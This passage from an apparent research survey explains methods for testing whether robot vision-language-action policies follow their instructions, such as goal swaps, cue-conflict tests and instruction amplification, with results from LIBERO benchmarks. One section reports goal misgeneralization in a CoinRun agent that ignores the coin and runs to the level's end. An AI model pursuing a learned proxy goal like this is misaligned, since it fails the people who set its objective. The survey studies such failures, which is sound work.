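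In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that corrupting an instruction can disrupt an agent beyond depriving it of information. Their π0 succeeded in 25.2% of episodes with a blank instruction, but in only 7.8% at the heaviest level of masking, where they replaced words at random with a mask marker. An instruction with a few real words left contains more information than a blank one, so the extra loss probably came from the unfamiliar markers.

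After training on many rewordings of each instruction, π0 succeeded about as often with normal instructions (94.6%, up from 94.2%), but its success rate rose to 41.9% with a blank instruction and to 52.8% with the heaviest masking. The scenes were equally informative before and after this training, so an ablation score partly measures how well a network handles unusual text.

Several checks help to separate disruption from lost information:

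- **Reword the goal without changing its meaning.** On Goal, Xie and Alanwar's OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of episodes with a paraphrase, so new wording alone can't explain its fall to 10 to 13% with unreadable text. Deleting 30% of the words left it at 67%.
- **Use more than one replacement.** π0.5's results with no instruction and with a random sentence are within about 8 percentage points of each other on every suite. This makes it less likely that they reflect a quirk of one input, although both inputs are unfamiliar.
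- **Check whether the agent can still do anything.** With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed some task on Goal in 94.0% of episodes, almost as often as with the right one. Its skills were intact, so it failed the original task mainly because it lacked the information. The official GR00T completed some task in only 43.5%, which leaves room for disruption. It could also have failed by blending the movements for two different tasks.

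Including blank inputs in training makes them familiar, but it can also change the behavior under study. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with some instructions randomly deleted, then asked for alternative objects in their modified Spatial scenes. The robot touched the named object in 9.5% of trials, down from 39.3%, and the usual object in 89.3%, up from 61.3%. The demonstrations without instructions had probably taught it to act on the scene alone. Jang and colleagues instead trained the robot to stay still when the input was blank, and success with normal instructions on Goal stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%.

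### Policies trained without a goal

Training a separate policy with no goal input avoids unfamiliar text. Language researchers call this comparison a partial-input baseline and have used it to find flaws in datasets. In natural language inference, for example, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence, which should have made the task impossible. It got about 67% of the answers right on a widely used dataset, where guessing would get about a third. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as using words like "nobody" in contradictions.

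A successful partial-input baseline shows that the missing input isn't necessary for a high score on that dataset, but it can't show whether another network, trained with all the inputs, uses the missing one. The 99.6% that Lian and colleagues' image-only policy scored on Object therefore reflects Object's scenes and demonstrations, and would be the same even if every policy trained with instructions followed them perfectly.

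An image-only robot policy can match recorded movements well and still fail when it has to act, as the policies in the driving simulator did. Lian and colleagues trained policies on two large collections of real robot recordings. The image-only policy had a prediction error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy that also received instructions. The researchers call these errors comparable, though the first is over 60% higher. In a simulator that looked different from the recordings, the image-only policy succeeded almost 0% of the time.

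When a partial-input baseline fails, the dataset may still contain shortcuts, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber warned in *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* (2019). They built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that appear only when both inputs are present. A model that sees both inputs can exploit these patterns without any real understanding, even though the partial-input baseline fails.

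The same warning applies to LIBERO's Goal suite. Image-only policies fail there, but a policy with instructions could succeed by linking a few keywords to memorized movements. Zhan and colleagues found that π0.5 averaged 95.2% success across LIBERO's four suites whether the words of each instruction were in their original order or a random one. With random order, it must have succeeded in at least about 81% of Goal episodes, even if it was perfect on the other three suites. The instructions clearly mattered there, since its success rate collapses when they are blank, but it could do most of the tasks without using word order.

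## Swapping the goal while everything else stays fixed

In a goal swap, the experimenter gives the agent a different goal that is feasible in the same scene, keeps the scene and starting state fixed, and records which goal the agent achieves. This tests whether the agent follows the goal it is given, which blanking the goal input can't do because it leaves the agent with no goal to follow.

### The procedure and its table

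1. Load a saved starting state and run an episode with the scene's usual goal.
2. Load the same state again and run an episode with a different feasible goal. Keep the time limit the same, and the random seed too if the policy or simulator uses one.
3. Check every candidate goal during the episode and record which one the agent achieves.
4. Repeat with the other feasible goals, then with more starting states and scenes.

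The results go into a table with a row for each goal the agent received and a column for each goal it achieved, plus a column for episodes in which it achieved none. The table below is for the cup-and-bowl robot that looks only at the wall. The robot runs one episode with each word in each of 50 green rooms and 50 white rooms.

| Room and word | Fetched the cup | Fetched the bowl | Fetched neither |
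|---|---|---|---|
| Green, "cup" | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Green, "bowl" | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| White, "cup" | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| White, "bowl" | 0 | 50 | 0 |

In green rooms, every episode falls in the "cup" column, whatever the word. If the robot followed the word, its episodes would switch columns when the word changed. The experimenter needs to count each room color separately, because pooling them would give 50 cups and 50 bowls for each word, and the robot would look as if it chose at random.

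*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark where every scene contains several objects the robot could fetch. Whenever a robot completed a wrong task, the researchers tabulated the object requested against the object picked up. π0.5's mistakes were concentrated in a few cells of the table. For example, it often picked up an apple when the instruction asked for a tomato. The mistakes of a diffusion policy, which had no pretrained language and vision model, were spread over the whole table. π0.5 was probably using the instruction but misidentifying the object, while the diffusion policy behaved more like one that grabs whatever is there. But π0.5 made more of these mistakes in total, because it was skilled enough to finish a wrong task. The number of wrong goals an agent achieves therefore means little without its general success rate.

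Wilcox and colleagues summarize the results as a "language following rate", S / (S + D), where S is the rate of completing the requested task and D the rate of completing another one. On familiar tasks with one arm, π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of episodes and had a following rate of 87.6%, which implies that it did a wrong task in about 9% of episodes and no task in about 28%. The formula leaves out the 28%, so a high following rate could hide many episodes in which the robot completes no task. The cup-and-bowl robot that stands still whenever word and wall disagree never fetches the wrong object, so its following rate is 100%, even though it never follows the word when the two disagree.

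Some episodes don't fit any column. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) classifies the results of altered instructions as the original task, another task or a hybrid of the two. On LIBERO's Goal suite, altered instructions could trigger another behavior from the demonstrations, even one that didn't satisfy the request. A program that checks only for completed tasks might record a hybrid as "none".

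### Success on the old goal and on the new one

After a swap, success on the old goal, the one that usually goes with the scene, shows how much the agent relies on its goal input, and success on the new goal shows how well it follows that input. People often confuse the two measures because both come from the same episodes and are called success.

The table below gives both scores for three of the cup-and-bowl robots. The first three columns of numbers show how often the robot fetched the object the word named in tests where the word matched the wall's usual object in 90%, 50% and 0% of episodes. The last column shows how often it fetched the wall's usual object when the word named the other one.

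| Robot | Ordinary test (90% match) | Random word (50% match) | Word always contradicts wall (0% match) | Old goal, when word contradicts wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the word, drops one object in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Looks only at the wall | 90% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Stands still when word and wall disagree | 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The wall-only robot's score is the proportion of episodes in which the word matches the wall, so it falls from 90% to 50% to 0% even though the robot does the same thing in every green room. A robot that followed the word in 60% of episodes and the wall in the rest would score 96%, 80% and 60% if it never dropped anything. It would score higher than the clumsy but obedient robot in the ordinary test.

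The last two columns are both necessary. The obedient robot and the one that stands still both score zero on the old goal, so we need the new goal to tell them apart. Success on the new goal alone, however, doesn't distinguish the robot that stands still from the wall-only one.

Making every word contradict the wall gives the widest spread of scores, but the wall then predicts the word perfectly again, in reverse. A policy that was still learning during the test could pick up this new pattern. Running both words in every room avoids the problem, and the experimenter can calculate all the scores from the same episodes.

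### The wrong-instruction probe

Li and colleagues measured reliance for three policies on all four LIBERO suites, using a "wrong-instruction" probe. They used their fixed rule to pick another task's instruction for each scene, but kept the success check for the original task. A success therefore means the robot did the original task even though the instruction named a different one. They ran 250 episodes for most combinations of policy and suite, and 100 for each policy on Long and for π0.5 on Object. They paired each episode with one that had the correct instruction and the same starting state.

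Their summary figure is the language share:

language share = (correct − wrong) / correct

Here "correct" and "wrong" are the success rates on the old task with the right and the wrong instruction, so the share is the same as reliance. For base OpenVLA on Spatial, it is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or 97%. Each cell below gives "correct", "wrong" and the share, in that order.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
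|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 → 74.4 (23%) | 98.0 → 96.4 (2%) | 100.0 → 0.0 (100%) | 95.0 → 87.0 (8%) |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 72.4 (27%) | 98.0 → 32.0 (67%) | 97.2 → 0.0 (100%) | 95.0 → 58.0 (39%) |
| Base OpenVLA | 85.6 → 2.4 (97%) | 87.6 → 1.2 (99%) | 76.0 → 0.0 (100%) | 55.0 → 0.0 (100%) |

OpenVLA-OFT needed the instruction for 2% of its success on Object and all of its success on Goal, so the LIBERO-Plus claim that it works like a policy with no language input holds on Object but not on Goal. The average across the four suites describes none of them well. On average, OpenVLA-OFT still did the old task in 64% of wrong-instruction episodes, which would suggest a policy that mostly ignores language. Having a separate network for each suite does not fully explain the differences between suites, because π0.5 used a single network and the share of its success that needed the instruction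 still ranged from 27% to 100%.

The shares also vary between tasks within a suite, so a low average does not mean that the policy relies on the instruction a little in every task. OpenVLA-OFT's 23% on Spatial is an average over tasks with shares from −14% to 83%, and π0.5's shares on Object range from 0% to 100%. (A negative share means that the robot did better with the wrong instruction, which is probably noise with 25 episodes per task.)

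Surprisingly, base OpenVLA needed the instruction for 99% of its success on Object, even though the demonstrations there let a policy infer the task from the scene. A policy therefore doesn't necessarily use a scene cue, even one that is enough to solve the task. Base OpenVLA has the same underlying language model as OpenVLA-OFT and learned from the same demonstrations. What made the two behave differently is unclear, because OpenVLA-OFT also receives a wrist-camera image and the robot's joint readings, and it produces its actions differently.

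### Why the share is an upper bound

The language share counts every lost success as one that needed the instruction. But a wrong instruction may also lead the robot to abandon a task it could have done with no instruction. One example is the cup-and-bowl robot that obeys any word but relies on the wall when the word is missing. Swapping the word cuts its success on the old goal from 100% to zero, so its language share is 100%. Yet it needs the word in only a tenth of ordinary episodes, those in which the wall would mislead it.

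Something like this seems to happen with π0.5 on Object, where its share is 67%. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, which removes information without naming another target, π0.5 lost only about a third of its success. So perhaps half of the 67% is due to misdirection, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different laboratories.

None of the wrong instructions on Long was feasible, so the shares there, including OpenVLA-OFT's 87.0%, are weak evidence of how each model would respond to a feasible request. *InstructMove* (2026) describes a policy that could find a newly named object when it was present, but still reached for something in at least 99% of trials when the object was absent. On Object, four of the ten wrong instructions named an absent item, but excluding them changes little. OpenVLA-OFT still did the old task in 96.0%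 of the remaining episodes, and base OpenVLA in 2.0%.

A high share also doesn't show that the policy followed the new instruction. Base OpenVLA almost never did the old task on Spatial or Object after a swap, but the probe doesn't record what it did instead. It may have carried out the new instruction, or it may have moved its arm without completing any task. The swaps by Xie and Alanwar provide this information for OpenVLA-OFT on Goal, where the policy completed the new task in 97% of episodes, as did π0.5. Together with the zeros for the old task, this is strong evidence that the instruction determines which task the policies do on that suite, at least among the ten instructions they had trained on.

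After retraining base OpenVLA on reworded instructions, Li and colleagues also used the probe to check whether the model had become insensitive to wording because it no longer used the instruction. The share was still 97%.

### Naming a different object

On LIBERO's Object suite, Jiang and colleagues changed only the name of the target in instructions such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", substituting each of the five other items in the scene in turn. They scored both the old and the new goal. All five alternatives were visible and reachable, and each was a target somewhere in the training data. They then repeated the test on real robots with six layouts of the same six objects.

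They scored attempts separately from completions. An attempt means that the robot made a committed approach to an object or tried to manipulate it.

| Setting | Policy | New object: attempted | New object: completed | Old object: attempted | Old object: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
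| Simulation | Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots seldom tried for the new object, so clumsiness can't explain the low completion rates on it. When π0.5 tried in simulation, it succeeded 88% of the time. On the real robot, it completed about half of its attempts at the new object, compared with 92% for the old one, so its completion rate there understates how often it pursued the new goal.

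LingBot-VA's results show why attempts and reliance have to be read together. The model succeeded in 99.6% of Object episodes with the correct instruction and still completed the old task in 84.4% after the swap, so its reliance was about 15%. That figure doesn't measure how often it followed the new instruction, since it attempted the new object in only 1.8% of trials. In most of the episodes where it no longer completed the old task, it went for the old object but failed to deliver it. The unfamiliar pairing of words and scene seems to have disturbed its movements more than its choice of object.

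Three groups got conflicting results for π0.5 on Object. After a swap, it completed the old task in 69.5% of trials for Jiang and colleagues, 32.0% for Li and colleagues, and 30% for Xie and Alanwar. Reliance is therefore either about 29% or about 67% for what is nominally the same policy on the same suite. The different sets of wrong instructions probably don't explain the gap, since Xie and Alanwar used only feasible ones and still got nearly the same result as Li and colleagues. Results for meaningless instructions don't show a similar gap, as π0.5 succeeded in 64.9% of episodes in one laboratory and 62 to 72% in another. The cause could be a different version of the network or some detail of the evaluation program. Until someone finds it, the exact figures for π0.5 on Object deserve little weight, though all three groups found that it often kept doing the old task.

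### Where the new object is

A robot can go to the right object without locating it in the image. Suppose the milk stood at the back left of the table in every training episode that asked for milk. A policy could learn to link the word "milk" to that spot and reach there. If the milk is still there during a swap, the policy will appear to follow the instruction. The word did determine where the robot reached, but the policy will fail once someone moves the milk.

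*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) separates these cases by recording where the gripper first closes after a swap. There are three places to check: the old target's location, the requested object's location in training, and the requested object's current location. Going to the first suggests that the scene determined the action. Going to the second suggests a memorized link between words and places, and only the third requires the policy to find the requested object. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third VLA, TurboVLA, went to the old target's location, so the instruction barely changed where the arm went.

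The test works only if the three places are different. An experimenter who wants to know how a policy follows the goal, and not just whether it does, should therefore choose starting states in which the requested object has moved. Moving the object makes the test harder for the robot, so the experimenter should separately check that the robot can pick it up from its new position when no competing objects are present.

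### Swapping the goal for a single step

Full episodes are slow, especially on real robots. A faster version of the swap gives the policy one recorded observation with several different goals and compares the predicted actions without executing them. Li and colleagues timed one query to OpenVLA-OFT at about a tenth of a second on a data-center graphics card, so comparing ten goals takes about a second.

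Many policies predict a short sequence of H actions at a time, each consisting of C numbers. LIBERO's actions have seven: three for the gripper's change in position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. A common measure of the difference between goals g and g′ in state s is the mean squared difference:

D = (1 / HC) Σ_h Σ_c [a_hc(s, g′) − a_hc(s, g)]²

Here a_hc(s, g) is the c-th number in action h when the goal is g. If the policy generates its actions from random noise, the noise must be the same for both goals. Otherwise D will be above zero even when the goal has no effect.

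This test measures sensitivity, and D can be large even when the robot doesn't pursue the new goal at all. For example, a gripper might have the old target 20 cm to its left and the new one 20 cm to its right. If the policy moves it 2 cm to the left at each step under the old goal and 1.5 cm to the left under the new one, the prediction has changed by a quarter, but the gripper still arrives at the old target, after 14 steps instead of 10. Even a first step to the right might not last, because the policy receives a new image after each movement, and each image can turn it back toward the usual object.

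Data from Jiang and colleagues are consistent with this. They recorded one successful Object episode for each of their four policies, then reran the planning at every point where the policy had planned its next movements. They changed the instruction, kept the images, robot state and noise the same, and compared action estimates taken from successive layers of the network. Naming a different visible object changed the estimates, although the same kind of swap rarely redirected the robot in full episodes. Random sentences generally changed the estimates more. The size of the change therefore doesn't measure how well a policy follows an instruction. The ranking is tentative because it comes from one episode per policy, but the object swaps alone support the same conclusion.

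Finding no change at all is more conclusive. Suppose the policy and simulator are deterministic, and the policy predicts the same action under a new goal at every step of the old episode. The first action is then the same under both goals, so the second observation and second action are also the same, and so on to the end. The experimenter can conclude that the new episode would have been identical to the old one without running it. The actions must match exactly at every step, because even a robot that follows its goal perfectly might start two different tasks in the same way. For example, putting the bowl on the plate and putting it on the stove both begin with picking up the bowl.

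Experimenters learn more by working out where the predicted movement would take the gripper and checking whether it gets closer to the object named by each goal. *LA4VLA* (2026) compares predicted endpoints under opposite instructions. The endpoints separated well when each instruction came with its own matching image, as in ordinary testing, but no longer separated clearly when the experimenters substituted another image from the same scene. Much of the separation that seemed to come from the instructions had come from the images. A single-step swap should therefore use one image for all the goals, taken at a moment when the goals call for different movements and the robot hasn't yet started toward one of them. For the plate and the stove, that moment is just after the gripper has lifted the bowl.

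## Setting the goal against cues in the environment

When a robot keeps doing its old task after a goal swap, something other than the goal input determined its behavior, but the swap doesn't show what. If a robot fetches the cup from a green room when the goal input is "bowl", it may be responding to the wall color, going to whatever is on the left, or fetching cups in every room. In a cue-conflict test, the experimenter separates these explanations by changing the goal input and a suspected scene cue independently, so that they sometimes call for different behavior, and recording which one the agent follows.

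### Crossing the goal with the cue

The full design has four conditions: the goal and the cue agree, they conflict, the cue is absent, or the goal is absent. For the cup-and-bowl robot, removing the cue means painting the wall gray, a color the robot has never seen with either object. Removing the goal means leaving the word blank. The table shows what four robots would fetch.

| Robot | Word and wall agree | Word and wall conflict | Gray wall, with word | Colored wall, no word |
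|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the word, and uses the wall only if there is no word | named object | named object | named object | wall's usual object |
| Follows the wall, and uses the word only if the wall is gray | named object | wall's usual object | named object | wall's usual object |
| Looks only at the wall | named object | wall's usual object | either, at random | wall's usual object |
| Stands still when word and wall disagree | named object | nothing | named object | wall's usual object |

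Suppose one robot looks only at the wall, and another reads the goal word only when the wall is gray. Swapping the goal in green and white rooms can't distinguish them, because both seem to ignore the word there. Swapping it in a gray room can, and the difference matters because only the second robot would follow instructions in a new building.

The four combinations of word and wall color also give a size for each influence. If F(w, c) is the chance that the robot fetches the cup when the word is w and the wall color is c, then

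word effect = ½ [F(cup, green) − F(bowl, green) + F(cup, white) − F(bowl, white)]

wall effect = ½ [F(cup, green) − F(cup, white) + F(bowl, green) − F(bowl, white)]

A robot that follows the word in 60% of conflicts and the wall in the other 40% has a word effect of 0.6 and a wall effect of 0.4. The robot that stands still in every conflict has 0.5 for both, the same as a robot that follows the word in half of conflicts and the wall in the other half. The experimenter therefore needs the separate results as well as the two averages.

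### Agents without a goal input

The moved-coin experiment mentioned earlier set up a cue conflict for an agent with no goal input. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for in training. Because this agent couldn't be told to get the coin, the experiment shows what it pursued but doesn't test whether it would follow an instruction.

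The coin still had some influence on the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident, and their agent ran into the visible coin more often than that.

An agent that heads for "the end of the level" could have learned either to move right or to move to the wall. To tell which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. In another game, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it was following color more than shape. Each of these tests distinguishes only between explanations the experimenters had thought of. An agent that had learned to follow some other feature of the maze could have produced the same result.

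In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) combined the two situations in a simple environment where a goal input could specify only some of the possible goals. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain why an agent chose one over another. They suggest that subtle features of the environment select the goal, acting as a second goal input that nobody designed. If so, an agent that seems to obey at random may be responding consistently to a cue the experimenter hasn't considered. Experimenters could look for features of the scene that predict the agent's failures to help decide which cue to vary next.

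### New instructions in familiar scenes

LIBERO-CF, the benchmark by Fang and colleagues, gives robots new but feasible instructions in LIBERO's familiar scenes. It has 50 tasks in four suites, and each policy attempted every task 50 times. The researchers report a "faithful" rate for the object or task in the instruction and a "biased" rate for the one that usually goes with the scene. These are the results for π0.5:

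| Suite | What the new instruction asks for | Touched named object | Touched usual object | Completed new task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | an object that was only background in training | 39.3% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 56.9% |
| CF-Object | a different object | 11.4% | 68.8% | 5.8% | 66.8% |
| CF-Long | a multi-step task with new targets | 51.6% | 58.4% | 15.8% | 50.4% |
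| CF-OOD | an object absent from the LIBERO training data | 20.7% | 74.0% | 6.9% | 69.6% |
| Average | | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0.5 completed the usual task more than four times as often as the new one, so it was mostly carrying out a familiar task competently. OpenVLA-OFT was more extreme, touching the named object in 4.7% of trials and the usual one in 83.6%. But the bias isn't universal. X-VLA, a smaller policy, completed the new task in 47.6% of CF-Long trials and the usual one in 9.1%, although it never completed the new task on CF-Object.

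The π0.5 figures seem reliable. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports a separate run of three of the suites, with completion rates for the new tasks within half a percentage point of these figures.

So far this is a goal swap scored both ways, since only the instruction changes. Fang and colleagues also removed the usual object from the CF-Spatial scenes while keeping the same instructions. Averaged across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the rate of touching the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. This fits π0.5's earlier results, which suggested that the usual object was drawing the robots away, but removing it also clears space around the other objects. Removing a different object would show how much of the gain comes from the extra space.

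Removing the usual object raised the share of trials in which OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object from 6.8% to only 31.9%. The remaining layout may still have led the model to reach for the empty spot, or the model may never have learned to find the named object in that scene. Recording where the gripper closes would help distinguish these explanations.

### Amplifying the instruction

An instruction might push a robot toward the right object but too weakly to overcome the scene. If so, making the push stronger should restore obedience. Fang and colleagues designed a method called counterfactual action guidance to improve robots in this way, and it also works as a test. The program predicts the robot's next movements twice from the same images, once with the instruction (a₁) and once without it (a₀), and then exaggerates the difference:

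a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

With ω = 1, the robot behaves normally, and larger values strengthen the instruction's effect. Suppose the usual object is to the left and the named one is to the right. The gripper would move 2 cm to the left without an instruction and moves 1.5 cm to the left with it, so the instruction shifts the movement 0.5 cm to the right. At ω = 3 the gripper still moves 0.5 cm to the left, but at ω = 5 it moves 0.5 cm to the right. If the instruction had not changed the movement at all, raising ω would not have changed it either.

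Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. They obtained a₀ either by dropping the instruction from the same network or by training a separate policy on images alone. The separate policy usually worked better, and the table shows its effect on the LIBERO-CF averages.

| Policy | Touched named object | Completed new task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% → 11.3% | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% |
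| π0 | 28.8% → 37.3% | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% → 46.3% | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% |

π0.5 went for the named object half as often again, which is good evidence that in some of its failures the instruction had been pushing the right way, only too weakly. OpenVLA-OFT's results are much less encouraging. It completed the usual task far less often, but it hardly ever completed the new one, so the guidance mostly spoiled its old behavior without replacing it. Anyone who looked only at the fall in the "biased" rate would have overestimated how much obedience the guidance restored.

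When guidance fails, the instruction may have had no useful effect to amplify, or the robot may lack the skill, and Fang and colleagues note that guidance can't supply a missing skill. They trained π0.5 on a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and none of the alternative tasks. Guidance then raised success at putting a cup on a plate from 3 trials in 10 to 8 in 10, but success at three other tasks stayed at zero. With two demonstrations of one of those three, picking up the left-hand cup, π0.5 succeeded in 4 trials without guidance and 8 with it.

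Guidance also amplifies whatever response the robot has learned to a word, even a wrong one. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes a test in which the alphabet soup swaps places with another object while the instruction stays the same. Without guidance, π0.5 reached the soup in 21 of 50 episodes. With guidance, it reached the soup in only 5, and most of its grasps landed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been in training. The robot had partly learned to respond to "soup" by reaching for a particular place, and guidance strengthened that response. In the same experiments, guidance also lowered π0.5's success on the standard LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. An experimenter who uses guidance as a test should therefore include ordinary episodes to measure how much guidance itself disrupts the robot.

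### Weakening a cue step by step

Another way to measure a cue's influence is to make it less reliable by degrees. Psychologists do this with perception. They give a person two slightly different cues to the same quantity, such as a position, and calculate from the answer how much weight each cue received. If the errors of an image and a sentence vary independently, with variances σ_v² and σ_t², an ideal observer would give the image a weight of

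w = σ_t² / (σ_v² + σ_t²)

Suppose the image is typically off by 0.06 and the sentence by 0.03. The weight on the image is then 0.0009 / 0.0045, or 0.2. If the image indicates position 0.50 and the sentence indicates 0.60, the best answer is 0.58.

Xie and Alanwar applied this method to six models that answer questions about images. Each model had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line. The researchers separately varied, over six levels each, the blur of the marker and the vagueness of a sentence about its position, which ranged from an exact number to a wide range. All six models relied more on the image when it was the more reliable cue, but the weights they gave the two cues changed only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer's.

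Those weights don't show how the models reached their answers. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the middle of the range in the sentence. A model that copies the sentence 70% of the time and reads the image the rest of the time has an average image weight of 0.3, the same as a model that gives the image a weight of 0.3 every time. The same problem applies to robots, since a robot that obeys in 70% of conflicts may be following the instruction in some scenes and the layout in others.

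Xie and Alanwar also weakened instructions that conflicted with a robot's starting scene. On LIBERO's Goal suite, the robots completed the instructed task at these rates:

| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Gibberish or empty | 10–13% | 7–12% |

On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0 to 1% of episodes at every level, including the original sentence, and the scene's own task in 97 to 100%. Because the model almost never followed even the original instruction, weakening it could not be used to measure how strong the competing cue was. The version trained on all four suites followed the instruction in 98% of Goal episodes but 0% of Object episodes, so whether the same network follows its instruction can depend on the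 suite.

To measure how strongly the scene influences the robot on Object, an experimenter would have to weaken the cues in the scene instead. It would be better to change only the part of the scene that identifies the task, such as the groceries around the target, than to blur the camera images, because the robot needs those images to move accurately whatever task it has chosen. When Xie and Alanwar blurred and added noise to the images on Goal, completion of the instructed task fell from 97% to as low as 11%, and it fell by the same proportion at every level of the instruction.

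### A cue that the policy didn't learn

The contrast between Goal and Object suggests that policies stop using instructions when the scene already reveals the task. But the comparison covers only a few suites, which also differ in other ways, so it can't establish a cause. Xie and Alanwar therefore tried to produce the effect deliberately. They fine-tuned base OpenVLA on the Goal demonstrations with a small colored square in the corner of every third-person camera image. Each of the ten tasks had its own color, so the square revealed the task in every training frame. They trained a control policy the same way but without the square.

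The policy with the square did not behave like the Object policies, so a perfectly predictive cue was not enough to displace the instruction. When the square stood for one task and the instruction for another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task that matched the square in 7 to 8% of episodes, compared with 3 to 6% for the control. Removing the square, or switching it to match the instruction, changed no result by more than 5 points.

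Xie and Alanwar argue that base OpenVLA had already learned to use instructions, which were enough to predict the demonstrated actions, so further training put little pressure on it to learn to use the square. This explanation is plausible, but both policies had readable instructions throughout training, so the experiment can't show whether the network would have learned to use the square if the square had been the only cue. Training a third policy with the square and no instructions would have tested this.

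Someone who analyzed only the training data would have picked the square as the likeliest shortcut, and it had almost no influence.

### Conflicting results for π0.5

When instructions were swapped on Object, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes in Xie and Alanwar's tests, but in only 11.5% in tests by Jiang and colleagues. Laboratories also disagree about how often it keeps doing the old task.

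The choice of swaps doesn't explain the gap, because both groups used each of the other five objects in the scene in turn. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because Xie and Alanwar ran 250 episodes with each form of the instruction and saw the same split in every scene. If the episodes are independent, the margin of error around 28% is about 6 points. They also stopped each episode as soon as the robot completed any task. This could only have lowered their figure for the instructed task, since a robot that delivered the usual object first could not go on to deliver the other one.

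The software is a more promising explanation. Xie and Alanwar used a public version of π0.5 for LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, and ran it with LeRobot's code. Jiang and colleagues based theirs on OpenPI, the code from π0.5's developers. Fang and colleagues used the official LIBERO weights, and their figures on CF-Object, 5.8% for the new task and 66.8% for the usual one, are much closer to those of Jiang and colleagues. Running both sets of weights in the same program would help show whether the weights or the programs are responsible. Until then, an obedience rate for "π0.5" needs to be reported with the exact version of the network.

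Memorized locations may explain some of the 42% of Xie and Alanwar's episodes in which π0.5 completed neither the instructed task nor the usual one. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0.5 usually reached for the place where the newly requested object had stood in training. If something else stands there, the robot may pick up a third object, and Xie and Alanwar's program would record "neither". But the finding about locations comes from only five pairings of scene and instruction, and Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 went for the usual object in 86.5% of trials.

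### When the conflict itself is new

The robot may also fail because it has never seen the conflict before. All ten Goal tasks share a tabletop, so swapping their instructions gives the robot a combination much like ones it saw in training. On Object, a swap pairs an instruction with a layout that never accompanied it. Some of the difference between Goal and Object (97% versus 0 to 1%) could therefore come from unfamiliarity rather than from the robot following the layout over the instruction.

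Removing the cue helps to separate these explanations. When Fang and colleagues took away the usual object, success doubled, even though the instruction was still new for that scene and the scene had become less familiar. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the failures that disappeared, though it may explain some of those that remained.

Experimenters could instead include conflicts in training so that they are familiar to the agent, but that would change the agent they are trying to measure. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random location in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level much less often.

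## Changing the goal partway through an episode

On LIBERO's Goal suite, goal swaps at the start of an episode showed that the instruction determines which task OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 begin. The instruction may matter less a second later, when the arm has moved and the gripper's position is also a clue to the task. An experimenter can test this by changing the goal partway through the episode.

Suppose a robot is given the word "cup" or "bowl" and uses it only until its gripper comes within 10 cm of an object, then picks up whatever is nearest. If the word never changes during an episode, the robot always fetches the named object. But if the word changes from "cup" to "bowl" when the gripper is 5 cm from the cup, the robot still fetches the cup. A test that sets the goal only once per episode can't distinguish this robot from one that uses the word throughout.

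### How to run the test

The experimenter picks a scene with several feasible goals, each of which the agent reliably achieves when given that goal alone. The agent starts with one goal, the source, and at a chosen step the experimenter replaces it with another, the target. The main result is a plot of success on the target against the time of the switch, with a switch at step 0 as the baseline.

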